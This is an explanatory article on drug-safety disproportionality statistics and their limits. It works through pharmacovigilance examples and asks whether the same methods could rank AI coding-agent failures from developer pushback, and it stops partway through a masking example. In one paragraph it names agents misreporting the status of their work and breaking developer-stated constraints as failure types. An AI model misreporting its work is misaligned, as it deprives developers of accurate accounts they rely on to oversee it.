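# Drug-safety signal detection applied to developer pushback on coding agents: what disproportionality statistics can and cannot say about failure rates

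## Spontaneous reports and why drug-safety agencies count them

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. Much of it relies on spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors and others submit voluntarily when they suspect that a drug caused a harmful event. Drug-safety agencies have gathered tens of millions of these reports and search them for disproportionality, meaning a drug and an event that are reported together more often than the rest of the database would predict. Such a pair may become a signal, which is information that suggests, but does not prove, a possible new link that deserves investigation. The method needs only a large stock of complaints sorted into categories, so it could be tried on other complaints, including those developers make to AI coding agents. Whether it would work there depends on what the records of those complaints contain and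 leave out.

### What trials miss

Before a drug goes on sale, its maker has usually tested it on a few thousand people. Trials tend to exclude pregnant women, children, the elderly and people with other severe illnesses (Izem, Sanchez-Kam and colleagues, 2018, *Sources of Safety Data and Statistical Strategies for Design and Analysis*). Trials are also short, and their designers enroll only enough patients to show that the drug works, which is far fewer than they would need to catch a rare harm. If a harm affects one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 trial patients take the drug, there is about a 74 percent chance that no case occurs. If one does occur, probably nobody will think much of a single odd illness among 3,000 people.

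Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug from the late 1990s, shows how clinical trials can miss a rare harm. Izem and colleagues recount that surveillance after the drug reached the market found 52 deaths from rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can cause kidney failure. It also found 385 nonfatal cases among an estimated 700,000 users in the United States. That is roughly one nonfatal case for every 1,800 users, so a trial of 3,000 patients might have produced one or two. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in August 2001.

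### Who reports, and what a report holds

US rules require manufacturers to report adverse events, which are harmful events that follow the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused them. The requirement covers events anywhere in the world for any product the manufacturer sells in the US. Patients and health professionals report voluntarily. Because manufacturers can report only the events they hear about, many of the mandatory reports also depend on someone choosing to tell the company.

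Who volunteers reports varies widely between countries. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found that consumers account for 53.4 percent of reports in the main US drug database and physicians for 25.0 percent. In Japan's database, physicians account for 70.5 percent and consumers for 7.4 percent. Japan built its system around health professionals, so the low consumer share is not evidence that Japanese patients notice fewer side effects.

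A report holds details of the patient, the event and the drugs, partly in fixed fields and partly in free text. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, combines the original report and any follow-ups into one case, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. Many fields are empty. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, found that 38.5 percent of US reports did not give the patient's age. No one checks the contents before they enter the database, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cautions that a report reflects "only the reporter's observations and opinions".

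Agencies and companies translate each free-text description into a term from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that similar reports can be counted together. Otherwise, if one patient wrote that her skin was crawling and another that he itched all over for weeks, a computer would not group the two reports. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* lists the dictionary's five levels from the bottom up: lowest level terms, preferred terms, high-level terms, high-level group terms and system organ classes. Most counts use preferred terms. Itching, for instance, has the preferred term "pruritus", which belongs to the organ class for skin disorders.

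Across the four databases they compared, Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 preferred terms and 8,485 drugs in use. That makes about 208 million possible drug-event pairs, which is the practical reason for using statistics. How the dictionary divides events into terms also affects the results. "Acute kidney injury" and "subacute kidney injury" are separate preferred terms, so reports about a drug that damages kidneys may be split between them, leaving neither count large enough to attract notice. Broader terms avoid this split but can hide a distinctive harm in a common category.

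### The databases

For years the FDA collected drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026 it launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* confirms that the FAERS data moved into AEMS for the launch. According to the FDA, it previously handled about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases, covering drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and tobacco. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Nearly all published research and several of the agency's own pages still use the name FAERS.

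The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the European equivalent, EudraVigilance, and reports its size in the *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains for the World Health Organization, is the largest of the three. It held over 40 million cases from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024, according to its profile paper, *VigiBase* (2026).

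| Database | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS (now in AEMS) | 32.8 million reports | 11 March 2026 | Lakhan |
| FAERS | 26.3 million reports; 20.3 million without duplicates | 31 December 2025 | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| EudraVigilance | 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases | 31 December 2025 | EMA |
| VigiBase | 42.4 million reports; 39.5 million without duplicates | 31 December 2025 | Panajotovikj and Mestres |

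The two figures for FAERS are ten weeks apart and differ by more than 6 million. New reports explain little of the difference, because Lakhan's count for 2026 up to the launch is under 400,000. The two figures probably count different units. Lakhan counted reports as the dashboard displayed them, with no further removal of duplicates, and a single patient can generate an initial report and several follow-ups. EudraVigilance, for example, has almost two reports for every case. The rows also can't be added together to get a world total, because VigiBase contains more than half of what is in FAERS.

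### From flag to action

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A "signal of disproportionate reporting" is a calculated number showing that a drug-event pair is over-represented in the reports. A signal is a judgement that the evidence, from whatever source, makes a new link likely enough to be worth checking. A risk is the probability that a harm will occur in a population, combined with the harm's severity. A disproportionate number can lead to a signal, and a signal to the discovery of a risk, but each step requires work beyond the calculation.

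The EMA divides the work into detection, validation, confirmation, analysis and prioritisation, assessment, and a recommendation for action. During validation, a reviewer reads the reports and asks whether the cases resemble one another, whether the timing makes sense, whether something else could explain the event, and whether the product's official information already mentions it. Cutroneo and colleagues particularly emphasise the free-text narratives, which tend to contain the medical history and the sequence of events. Outside researchers who download FAERS do not get these narratives, for privacy reasons, so many published analyses do not go beyond detection.

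Few potential signals reach the EMA's expert committee on drug risks. In 2025 the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 in detail, 68 percent of them from screening EudraVigilance and most of the others from the scientific literature. They closed 894, kept 99 under observation, and sent 33 to the committee; the other 175 were still open. National authorities contributed 27 more, so the committee assessed 60 in all. It recommended a change to the product information for 26 of these and judged routine monitoring to be enough for 12. The 894 closures were not necessarily all false alarms, because a reviewer can also close a potential signal when the effect is real but already on the label. Still, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to understand data on side effects* says that analysis often finds no link between the drug and the event.

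Cetirizine, the allergy drug sold as Zyrtec, is a good example because the evidence at each stage is public, although the stages did not happen in the textbook order. Patients were the first to notice severe itching after stopping the drug. According to *Rebound Pruritus and Urticaria Post-discontinuation of Chronic Cetirizine Use*, they described it on forums and blogs, and the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre collected 12 such cases.

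*High‐risks drug adverse events associated with Cetirizine and Loratadine*, an academic analysis of FAERS, shows how the statistical flag appears in report counts alone. It counted 828 reports of "withdrawal syndrome" for cetirizine, with a reporting odds ratio of 15.53. This means the odds that a cetirizine report mentioned withdrawal syndrome were about fifteen times the odds for other drugs' reports. There is no sign that this particular calculation prompted the FDA to act.

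In its safety communication, the FDA (2025) reviewed 209 cases of itching after patients stopped cetirizine or its close relative levocetirizine. The cases were reported between April 2017 and July 2023, and in all of them the itching began within five days of stopping, with a median of two days. Patients had typically taken the drug for years (the median was 33 months), so a trial lasting a few weeks would have had little chance of finding the problem. This partly explains why a drug approved in 1995 got this warning in 2025. The most persuasive evidence is that the itching returned in 92 of 93 people who went back on the drug and then stopped again. People whose itching did not return had less reason to file a report, so the true proportion may well be lower, but coincidence seems an unlikely explanation.

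The FDA called the reaction rare relative to use because Americans bought an estimated 62.7 million over-the-counter packages of the two drugs in 2022. It also concluded that the evidence supported a causal relationship. In May 2025 it announced a new warning in the prescribing information and said it would ask manufacturers to add one to the over-the-counter label. For other signals, the FDA may find no link and do nothing, ask for more data, require a programme to manage the risk, or suspend or withdraw the drug from sale.

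### The missing denominator

The FDA did not give a rate, and said in its communication that it cannot determine how likely the itching is. Dividing 62.7 million packages by 209 cases gives one case per 300,000 packages, but that figure is almost meaningless. The packages cover one year, while the cases cover more than six, and one person buys many packages. Only people who stop after long use can have the reaction, and nobody knows how many of those who had it reported it to the FDA.

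A rate is the number of events that occurred divided by exposure, the amount of use in which an event could have occurred. A spontaneous reporting database supplies neither number. Exposure is missing because people who took the drug without trouble do not file reports, and the event count is incomplete because it includes only events that somebody recognised, blamed on the drug and bothered to report. The same 200 reports could come from 2 million users, 2,000 of whom had the event and one in ten of whom reported it, or from 20 million users, 200 of whom had the event and all of whom reported it. The rate is one in 1,000 in the first case and one in 100,000 in the second.

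This is why the FDA tells users of its dashboard that they cannot use the reports to estimate incidence, the rate at which events occur. For the same reason, a ranking of drugs by number of reports is nearly worthless as a guide to danger. The arthritis drug Humira comes first in Lakhan's list, with 662,612 reports, and aspirin has 492,061. These totals depend on how many people take a drug, how long it has been on the market and how readily people report, as well as on the drug's effects.

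An outside estimate of the number of users can fill part of the gap. Investigators had one for cerivastatin, so they could calculate reports per user and compare the drug with other statins. The result is still a reporting rate, and the true rate of harm may be much higher if many cases went unreported. Without such an estimate, investigators can only make comparisons within the database, checking whether an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of all other drugs' reports.

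### The same question about coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project at a developer's request. A session is one continuous conversation between the developer and the agent, made up of turns, each consisting of one developer message and the agent's work in response. When the work goes wrong, the developer may correct the agent, reject what it did, tell it that something has failed, or interrupt it. Any such visible objection is pushback. Pushback resembles a spontaneous report because somebody noticed a problem, held the agent responsible and objected. A failure that nobody noticed, or that the developer quietly repaired, produces no pushback. Researchers can sort pushback into failure types, such as breaking a constraint the developer had stated or misreporting the status of the work, much as agencies sort reports into MedDRA terms.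 Can the same counting rank those failure types by how often agents commit them, or only by how often developers object to them?

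## How the disproportionality statistics are calculated

All the disproportionality statistics are arithmetic on the same four counts. To test one drug against one event, an analyst sorts every report in the database by whether it names the drug and whether it names the event. In an invented database of 100,000 reports, the result might look like this:

| | Names the event | Names only other events | All reports |
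|---|---|---|---|
| Names the drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Names only other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |
| All reports | 230 | 99,770 | 100,000 |

One report can list several events, so counting reports and counting mentions can give different totals. The code in *R/lower_level_disprop_analysis.R*, in the R package pvda, counts reports. A report that lists both nausea and a rash counts once in the table for nausea and once in the one for rash.

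### Two ratios and an expected count

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares two shares. The event appears in 3 percent of the drug's reports and in about 0.2 percent of the reports for other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 / 0.00202 = 14.9

A PRR of 1 would mean that the event takes up the same share of both groups. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) makes the same comparison with odds, dividing the reports that name the event by those that do not:

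ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (30 / 970) / (200 / 98,800) = 15.3

The PRR and ROR agree closely here because the event is rare in both groups, but they differ more when the event is common. If an event appeared in half of one drug's reports and a quarter of the reports for all other drugs, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3. Analysts who use a few broad categories instead of thousands of narrow ones therefore need to say which ratio they are using.

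The odds version is older. *Benefits and strengths of the disproportionality analysis* (Montastruc, Sommet and colleagues, 2011) traces the approach to France in the early 1980s, where a researcher named Robert was investigating a cluster of birth defects. She compared 146 mothers of infants with spina bifida with 6,616 mothers of infants with other malformations, and found that the odds of having taken the epilepsy drug valproic acid were about 20 times higher in the first group. Later studies confirmed that the drug causes malformations. All the infants in her data had some malformation, just as every entry in a drug-safety database describes some harm.

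Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, argued that analysts should prefer the reporting odds ratio because it lets them treat the database as a case-control study. Reports of other events serve as the controls, and analysts can consider which of them are suitable. They also argued that the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) shares the deficiencies of an old measure that epidemiologists calculated from death registries. The calculation does not settle whether either ratio can be used to estimate risk.

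The ROR also has a convenient 95 percent confidence interval. It starts from the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = √(0.0333 + 0.0010 + 0.0050 + 0.00001) = 0.198

The analyst multiplies this standard error by 1.96, adds the result to and subtracts it from the logarithm of 15.3, and converts both figures back from logarithms, which gives an interval from 10.4 to 22.5. The smallest count, the 30 reports of the pair itself, accounts for about 85 percent of the sum under the square root, so a million more reports about other drugs would hardly narrow the interval.

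Other measures begin with an expected count, which is the number of reports that would name both the drug and the event if the two had nothing to do with each other. The event appears in 230 of 100,000 reports, so 1,000 reports about any drug should include about 2.3 of them:

expected = (a + b) × (a + c) / total = 1,000 × 230 / 100,000 = 2.3

Montastruc and colleagues print a formula with (c + d) in place of (a + c), which must be a mistake because it would give an expected count of 990. The expected count reflects only the pattern of reports in the database, not how many patients should have fallen ill. Comparing the observed count with it keeps a common drug and a common complaint from looking suspicious merely because they often appear together.

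Dividing 30 by 2.3 gives an observed-to-expected ratio of 13.0, a little less than the PRR, because the drug's own 30 reports are among the 230 used to calculate the expected count. The PRR excludes them from its comparison rate. This hardly matters with thousands of drugs, but Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, notes that the observed-to-expected ratio moves toward 1 as one drug comes to dominate the database. If the drug accounted for half of all reports and the two shares stayed at 3 and 0.2 percent, the PRR would still be 14.9, but the observed-to-expected ratio would be 1.9 and could not exceed 2 for any event. A collection of complaints about a handful of coding agents would have this problem from the start.

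### Rules for flagging a pair

An agency that screens millions of pairs needs a rule for deciding which ones deserve a person's attention. The best-known rule comes from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, who worked with the UK's Yellow Card reports. They required three or more cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from what independence would produce, and a value of about 4 corresponds to the conventional 5 percent significance level. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* of neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a FAERS-style disproportionality analysis, uses a version with a small correction for whole-number counts:

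chi-squared = total × (|ad − bc| − total/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For the worked table, the formula in *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* gives about 326, so the pair passes easily. Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 newly marketed drugs and flagged 481 pairs from 1996 to 1998. On closer evaluation, 70 percent were known reactions, 13 percent probably came from the disease being treated, and 17 percent needed further work.

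Another common rule requires the lower end of a 95 percent interval to be above 1, again with at least three reports. Analysts apply it to the ROR, and a study in the EMA's catalogue applied it to the PRR. Cutroneo and colleagues note that some analysts raise the minimum to five reports.

The minimum count matters more than it seems to. A second invented pair, in a database of the same size, has 50 reports for the drug, 100 for the event, and 2 that name both. The expected count is 0.05, so the raw ratio is 40. The PRR is 41, chi-squared is 42, and the interval for the ROR runs from 10.2 to 177. Judged by the lower limit, two reports look almost as convincing as thirty did, and only the three-report minimum keeps this pair off the list.

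Requiring at least three reports filters out most pairs that recur by chance. If 100,000 unrelated pairs each had an expected count of 0.05, about 120 would have two or more reports by chance, but only about 2 would have three or more. The cut-off is still crude, because it discards a pair with two reports entirely and accepts the ratio for a pair with three without adjustment.

### Shrinkage

Many of the drug-event pairs in any such database have very few reports. According to Norén, when the WHO's database held about 3.5 million reports, only around 600,000 of some 30 million possible pairs had occurred. Their median count was 2, and only 15 percent had more than 10 reports. If an analyst sorted these pairs by raw ratio, the top of the list would be mostly chance findings. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling each estimate toward "no association", strongly when there are few reports and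 weakly when there are many.

The information component (IC) does it by adding half a report to both sides:

IC = log2[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The half comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst states a belief before seeing the data and then revises it. Here the starting belief is that a pair's true ratio is probably around 1, and it carries as much weight as half a report observed where half a report was expected. The analyst then assumes that the observed count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, with a mean equal to the true ratio times the expected count. Combining this model with the starting belief and the observed count gives a gamma distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the true ratio is. Its mean is (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5), and the IC is the base-2 logarithm of that mean.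 An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and each increase of 1 doubles the ratio.

For the pair with two reports, the ratio falls from 40 to 2.5 / 0.55, or about 4.5, and the IC is 2.2. For the pair with thirty reports, the ratio falls only from 13.0 to 30.5 / 2.8, or 10.9, and the IC is 3.4, so the better-supported pair now ranks first.

The usual rule flags a pair if the lower end of the IC's 95 percent interval is above 0. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* gives an approximation that is easy to work by hand:

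lower limit = IC − 3.3 / (observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (observed + 0.5)^1.5

This comes to 2.8 for the pair with thirty reports and −0.4 for the pair with two, so the second pair fails even without a separate minimum count. According to the pvda documentation, a pair needs more than three reports to pass. Under the package's own formula, however, three reports are enough if the expected count is below about 0.34, though two are never enough.

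In 1998, Bate, Lindquist and Edwards introduced the IC to drug safety in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, which proposed using it to screen the WHO's database. The IC is based on the probability that a report names the event given that it names the drug, divided by the probability that any report names the event.

### The gamma-Poisson model

Adding half a report applies the same starting belief to every database. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) instead estimates it from the data. DuMouchel was screening FDA reports on 1,398 drugs and 952 events, a table with about 1.3 million cells, most of which held a 0 or a 1. One such cell gives very little information, but together the cells show how ratios in the database usually vary.

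CRAN's *Empirical Bayes Metrics with openEBGM* (2023), the guide to an R package that implements the model, works through an example using public reports on dietary supplements and similar products. The model assumes that the true ratios come from a mixture of two gamma distributions. The software estimates the mixture's five parameters by fitting it to all the pairs at once. In the example, the fit puts about 6.5 percent of pairs in a group whose ratios average about 8, and the rest in a group whose ratios average about 1.

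The method then updates the blend using each pair's count. For example, one report linked a product entered as "11 unspecified vitamins" to a cardiac function test, where the expected count was 0.0003. The raw ratio is 3,356, and the PRR is infinite because no other product had a report of that event. This single report raises the probability that the pair belongs to the high group from 6.5 to 35 percent. The pair's ratio is probably around 9.4 if it belongs to that group and around 1.3 if it doesn't. Averaging these two ratios on a logarithmic scale, weighted by the probability of each case, gives the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which is 2.63 here.

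The model shrinks a pair's ratio much less when the pair has more reports. The supplement Reumofan Plus had 16 reports of weight gain against 0.41 expected, a raw ratio of 39, and its EBGM is 23. The FDA has used this model routinely for drugs, and *Data Mining at FDA*, by Duggirala, Tonning and colleagues, plots how the raw ratio needed for an EBGM above 5 falls as reports accumulate. A pair with two reports needed a raw ratio of about 10,000, while a pair with ten needed about 100 and a pair with twenty about 10.

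Analysts usually flag a pair if its EB05 is at least 2. EB05 is the value that the true ratio exceeds with 95 percent probability under the model. The vitamin report has an EB05 of 0.52 and Reumofan Plus has 15.7. CRAN's guide calls the threshold of 2 "arbitrarily chosen", a fair description that could also apply to most of these cut-offs. In the guide's example, 131 of 17,189 pairs meet the threshold.

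The rules treat the two invented pairs as follows:

| Rule | 30 reports, 2.3 expected | 2 reports, 0.05 expected |
|---|---|---|
| PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, three or more reports | 14.9 and 326: flagged | 41 and 42: too few reports |
| Lower ROR limit above 1, three or more reports | 10.4: flagged | 10.2: too few reports |
| Lower IC limit above 0 | 2.8: flagged | −0.4: not flagged |
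| EB05 at least 2 | Depends on the rest of the database | Depends on the rest of the database |

### Three prostate-cancer drugs

*Interstitial pneumonia signals of apalutamide, darolutamide, and enzalutamide in FAERS and JADER* (Zheng, Zhao and Jin, 2026) examines three drugs that block the action of male hormones. Interstitial pneumonia is an inflammation of the lung tissue around the air sacs, and it can be fatal. The researchers searched FAERS and JADER, the Japanese database, and compared each drug with all other drugs in the same database. They called a result positive if there were at least three reports and the lower ROR limit was above 1.

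| Drug | Reports in FAERS | ROR in FAERS (95% interval) | ROR in JADER (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darolutamide | 3,059 | 7.30 (5.46–9.76) | 1.92 (1.40–2.64) |
| Apalutamide | 9,102 | 5.39 (4.34–6.71) | 3.68 (3.18–4.26) |
| Enzalutamide | 47,442 | 1.20 (1.01–1.44) | Did not meet the criterion |

All three drugs are positive in FAERS, but the disproportion ranges from sevenfold to an excess of only 20 percent for enzalutamide. Enzalutamide only just qualifies, and does so because it has so many reports. It would fail the rule of Evans and colleagues, which requires a PRR of at least 2, because the PRR for such a rare event is almost the same as the ROR and so is well below 2.

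The order of the drugs also differs between databases, with darolutamide first in FAERS and apalutamide first in JADER. The comparison group may be part of the reason, since a ratio also depends on what people report about every other drug. Zheng and colleagues also mention differences in prescribing, coding and awareness of drug-induced lung injury, and conclude that they could not separate these explanations using the reports.

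They write that darolutamide's high ratio does not establish that it causes the illness more often than the other two drugs, and that enzalutamide's negative result in Japan does not mean it carries no risk. They recommend that doctors investigate a new cough, breathlessness or fever in patients on these drugs, but not that doctors avoid prescribing them, which seems about as much as the ratios can support.

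### Chance and thousands of comparisons

A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from chance. It is valid only if the reports are independent and the four counts are correct. If someone entered each of the 30 reports in the first invented table twice, the ROR would double to 30.6 and its interval would become 22.7 to 41.1, which excludes the original 15.3. The interval would also be narrower relative to the estimate, so the duplicated data would look like stronger evidence. Shrinkage would correct little of this error, because it has little effect on a count as large as 60. Norén describes a real set of reports that were not independent, in which one dentist had submitted several about the same drug and reaction.

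Even with perfect reports, screening many pairs produces false alarms. For an unrelated pair, the lower end of a 95 percent interval lies above the no-association value about 2.5 percent of the time, although that figure is less reliable when counts are small. This rate is tolerable for a single pair, but an analyst who checks 10,000 unrelated pairs should expect about 250 flags. Duggirala and colleagues note that the PRR doesn't adjust for the number of pairs tested or for small counts. Shrinkage helps because many of the most extreme chance results involve only a few reports, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular share of flags will be true findings.

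Some analysts add a formal correction. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in JADER, used the three criteria of Evans and colleagues and then the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that grows with its rank. With 10,000 pairs and a 5 percent target, the limit is 0.000005 for the first p-value and 0.00001 for the second. The analyst finds the last p-value within its limit and keeps every pair up to that point. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the flags should be due to chance. Duplicates and publicity can still produce tiny p-values, and the correction does not remove those pairs.

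Agencies rely more on successive filters. When Bate and colleagues ran a routine quarterly screen of the WHO's database, 1,004 pairs passed the statistical test. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of the 307 concerned new drugs. Only 12 of those 53 were missing from the standard reference works, few enough for experts to read through.

Montastruc and colleagues object to searching this widely. They argue that an analyst should start with a pharmacological reason to suspect the drug, and that a systematic search for, say, cancer risks across all drugs leads to false findings. Norén, by contrast, considers open-ended screening necessary because there are so many possible pairs. He regards missing a problem as worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed problem never reaches a reviewer. His position is the stronger one for an agency that reviews what it flags,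 since nobody has a hypothesis about unexpected harms. The objection applies more to published analyses that report flagged pairs without reviewing them. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a systematic review of 92 pharmacovigilance studies, most of which had not dealt adequately with multiple testing.

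## What the ratios estimate, and when reporting habits cancel out

Confidence intervals and shrinkage deal only with chance. Even with so many reports that chance no longer mattered, what a ratio of reports measures would depend on how many people use each product, how often harm occurs and how readily people report it. A small model can keep these three factors separate.

### Where a report count comes from

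In the model, a product can be a drug or a coding agent, and an event can be a side effect or a failure type. The expected number of reports that name product i and event j is:

nᵢⱼ = Eᵢ × λᵢⱼ × ρᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢ is the exposure, such as the number of patients who took the drug. The true rate, λᵢⱼ, is the number of events per patient, and the reporting probability, ρᵢⱼ, is the chance that an event is reported. If 100,000 patients take a drug, 2 in every 1,000 suffer liver injury and doctors report 40 percent of the injuries, the database should receive 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.4 = 80 reports. An analyst sees only the number of reports, not the exposure, the true rate or the reporting probability.

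For two products and two events, the ROR is:

ROR = (n₁₁ / n₁₂) / (n₂₁ / n₂₂)

Both n₁₁ and n₁₂ contain E₁, so it cancels, and E₂ cancels in the same way. What remains is a ratio of true rates multiplied by a matching ratio of reporting probabilities:

ROR = [(λ₁₁ / λ₁₂) / (λ₂₁ / λ₂₂)] × [(ρ₁₁ / ρ₁₂) / (ρ₂₁ / ρ₂₂)]

This is why the method doesn't need exposure data. The bracketed λ terms give the ratio the analyst would get if people reported everything, and the bracketed ρ terms give the distortion introduced by reporting habits.

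However, λ is a rate per patient, including patients who could not have had the event. Only people who stop taking cetirizine can have withdrawal itching, for instance, so its rate depends partly on how many stop.

### When the reporting term equals 1

People report some products more readily than others, and some events more readily than others. Suppose that these are the only two habits at work, so that each reporting probability is a product factor times an event factor, ρᵢⱼ = αᵢ × βⱼ. The reporting term then becomes:

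(α₁β₁ / α₁β₂) / (α₂β₁ / α₂β₂) = (β₁ / β₂) / (β₁ / β₂) = 1

The distortion disappears, however large the two habits are. In this invented example, people report everything about drug A twice as readily as they do for drug B, and report liver injury twenty times as readily as headache:

| | Drug A, liver injury | Drug A, headache | Drug B, liver injury | Drug B, headache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
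| True rate per 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Events that occurred | 200 | 5,000 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Reporting probability | 40% | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| Expected reports | 80 | 100 | 80 | 200 |

The two drugs have the same number of liver reports, although the true rate is twice as high for drug A. The ROR is (80 / 100) / (80 / 200) = 2, which matches the true ratio.

Unlike the ROR, the PRR depends on the event factors, because its denominators include reports of both events. Liver injury makes up 80 of drug A's 180 reports and 80 of drug B's 280, so the PRR is 1.56. If people began to report headaches ten times as readily for both drugs, the PRR would rise to 1.93, while the ROR would still be 2.

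If a news story about drug A and the liver prompted doctors to report 80 percent of those injuries instead of 40, while every other reporting habit stayed the same, drug A's liver reports would rise to 160 and the ROR to 4, although no additional patient had fallen ill. If doctors instead came to see the injury as too familiar to report often and reported only 20 percent, the ROR would be 1. At 10 percent it would be 0.5, and the more harmful drug would look protective. In *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert-Bitter, Begaud and colleagues warn that unequal underreporting can likewise exaggerate, cancel or reverse a difference when analysts compare report counts for equal numbers of prescriptions.

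The cancellation result is well established in drug safety. In *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (2002), van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues divided underreporting into a factor for the whole database, one for the drug, one for the event and one for the particular drug-event combination. They proved that only the combination factor biases the odds ratio. So it doesn't bias the ratio if a new drug attracts more reports of every kind, or if people report fatal allergic reactions more often than mild stomach upsets.

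Van der Heijden and colleagues use hair loss as an example of a combination effect. Patients on chemotherapy expect and accept hair loss, so hardly anyone reports it. Terbinafine, an antifungal that many people take for a nail infection, usually for cosmetic reasons, rarely causes hair loss, but people report the cases relatively often. This difference in reporting comes from the specific pairing of drug and reaction, rather than from a general attitude to either one, and it makes the ROR too low for chemotherapy and too high for terbinafine. An analyst cannot estimate any of the four factors from the reports, according to van der Heijden and colleagues, so deciding whether the combination factor is near 1 requires knowledge of how people report.

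Even an unknown combination factor sometimes cancels out. The same researchers studied Dutch reports on diuretics, which make the body shed water, and signs of heart failure. The ROR was 1.29 among patients who were not taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller and 3.04 among those who were. Doctors might over-report or under-report heart failure with diuretics, but if the painkiller does not change that habit, both RORs are wrong by the same factor. Dividing 3.04 by 1.29 cancels that factor, so the association is about 2.4 times as strong with the painkiller, even if both RORs are wrong. Comparing one drug-event pair under two conditions therefore requires a weaker assumption than measuring the strength of the association itself.

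### Why reports cannot show which event is commonest

The cancellation that removes reporting habits also removes information about absolute event rates. If liver injury were ten times as common with both drugs, each drug would have 800 liver reports and the ROR would be (800 / 100) / (800 / 200), which is still 2. The tenfold increase multiplies both λ₁₁ in the numerator and λ₂₁ in the denominator, so it cancels. Multiplying every rate for drug A by ten also leaves the ROR at 2, since λ₁₁ and λ₁₂ rise together.

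Going back to the raw counts does not solve the problem. Suppose liver injury is 100 times as common as the table shows, but each case is one-hundredth as likely to be reported. Then 200 of every 1,000 patients on drug A suffer liver injury and 50 get a headache, so liver injury is now the more common of the two. The database still contains 80, 100, 80 and 200 reports, so every statistic calculated from those counts is unchanged, including the PRR, the IC and the EBGM. Doctors would reject this scenario at once, but only because they know from other sources how common liver injury is. For a new kind of product, such as a coding agent, there might be no such knowledge.

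Adding more products and events does not help either. A table of 5 products and 8 events has 40 counts, which yield 28 independent odds ratios. The other 12 numbers describe the product and event totals, which mix exposure, true rates and reporting habits, and nobody can separate these using the reports alone.

If the reporting term is 1, an ROR of 2 for liver injury therefore means that the ratio of liver injury to headache is twice as high with drug A as with drug B. An analyst can use the ROR to identify an event that is unusually common relative to a product's other events. That event may still be one of the product's rarest (in the table, headache is 25 times as common as liver injury with drug A), and drug B may be more dangerous overall.

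### Comparison groups that mix many events

Analysts usually compare an event with all other events, not with one chosen event. The exposure and product factors still cancel between two products, but the event factors do not cancel exactly:

ROR = (λ₁₁ / λ₂₁) × (sum of βₖλ₂ₖ) / (sum of βₖλ₁ₖ)

Each sum runs over all the other events k, with each β as a weight. The weights cancel only if the other events occur in the same proportions with both products.

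Suppose the two invented drugs also cause itching, in 10 of every 1,000 patients on drug A and 70 of every 1,000 on drug B, and that people report it as readily as headache. This adds 20 reports for drug A and 280 for drug B, and the ROR for liver injury becomes (80 / 120) / (80 / 480) = 4. If people then stopped reporting itching from either drug, the ROR would return to 2, so a reporting habit can halve the ratio for liver injury even though it concerns a different event and applies equally to both drugs.

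The proof by van der Heijden and colleagues treats "other events" as a single category with its own reporting factor, so it does not cover this problem. When the mix of events in that category differs between products, the category's average reporting probability can also differ, in a way that looks just like a combination effect.

Pooling all the other products creates a similar difficulty. Each product's weight in the background is proportional to its use and to how readily people report it, so a popular or notorious product can dominate the comparison.

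### Masking

If one product accounts for a large share of an event's reports, it raises the background rate against which analysts judge every other product. This can hide a real disproportionality, which is called masking. In another invented database, a masking drug is notorious for muscle breakdown:

| | Names muscle breakdown | Names only other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |
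| Masking drug | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| All other drugs | 190 | 94,810 | 95,000 |

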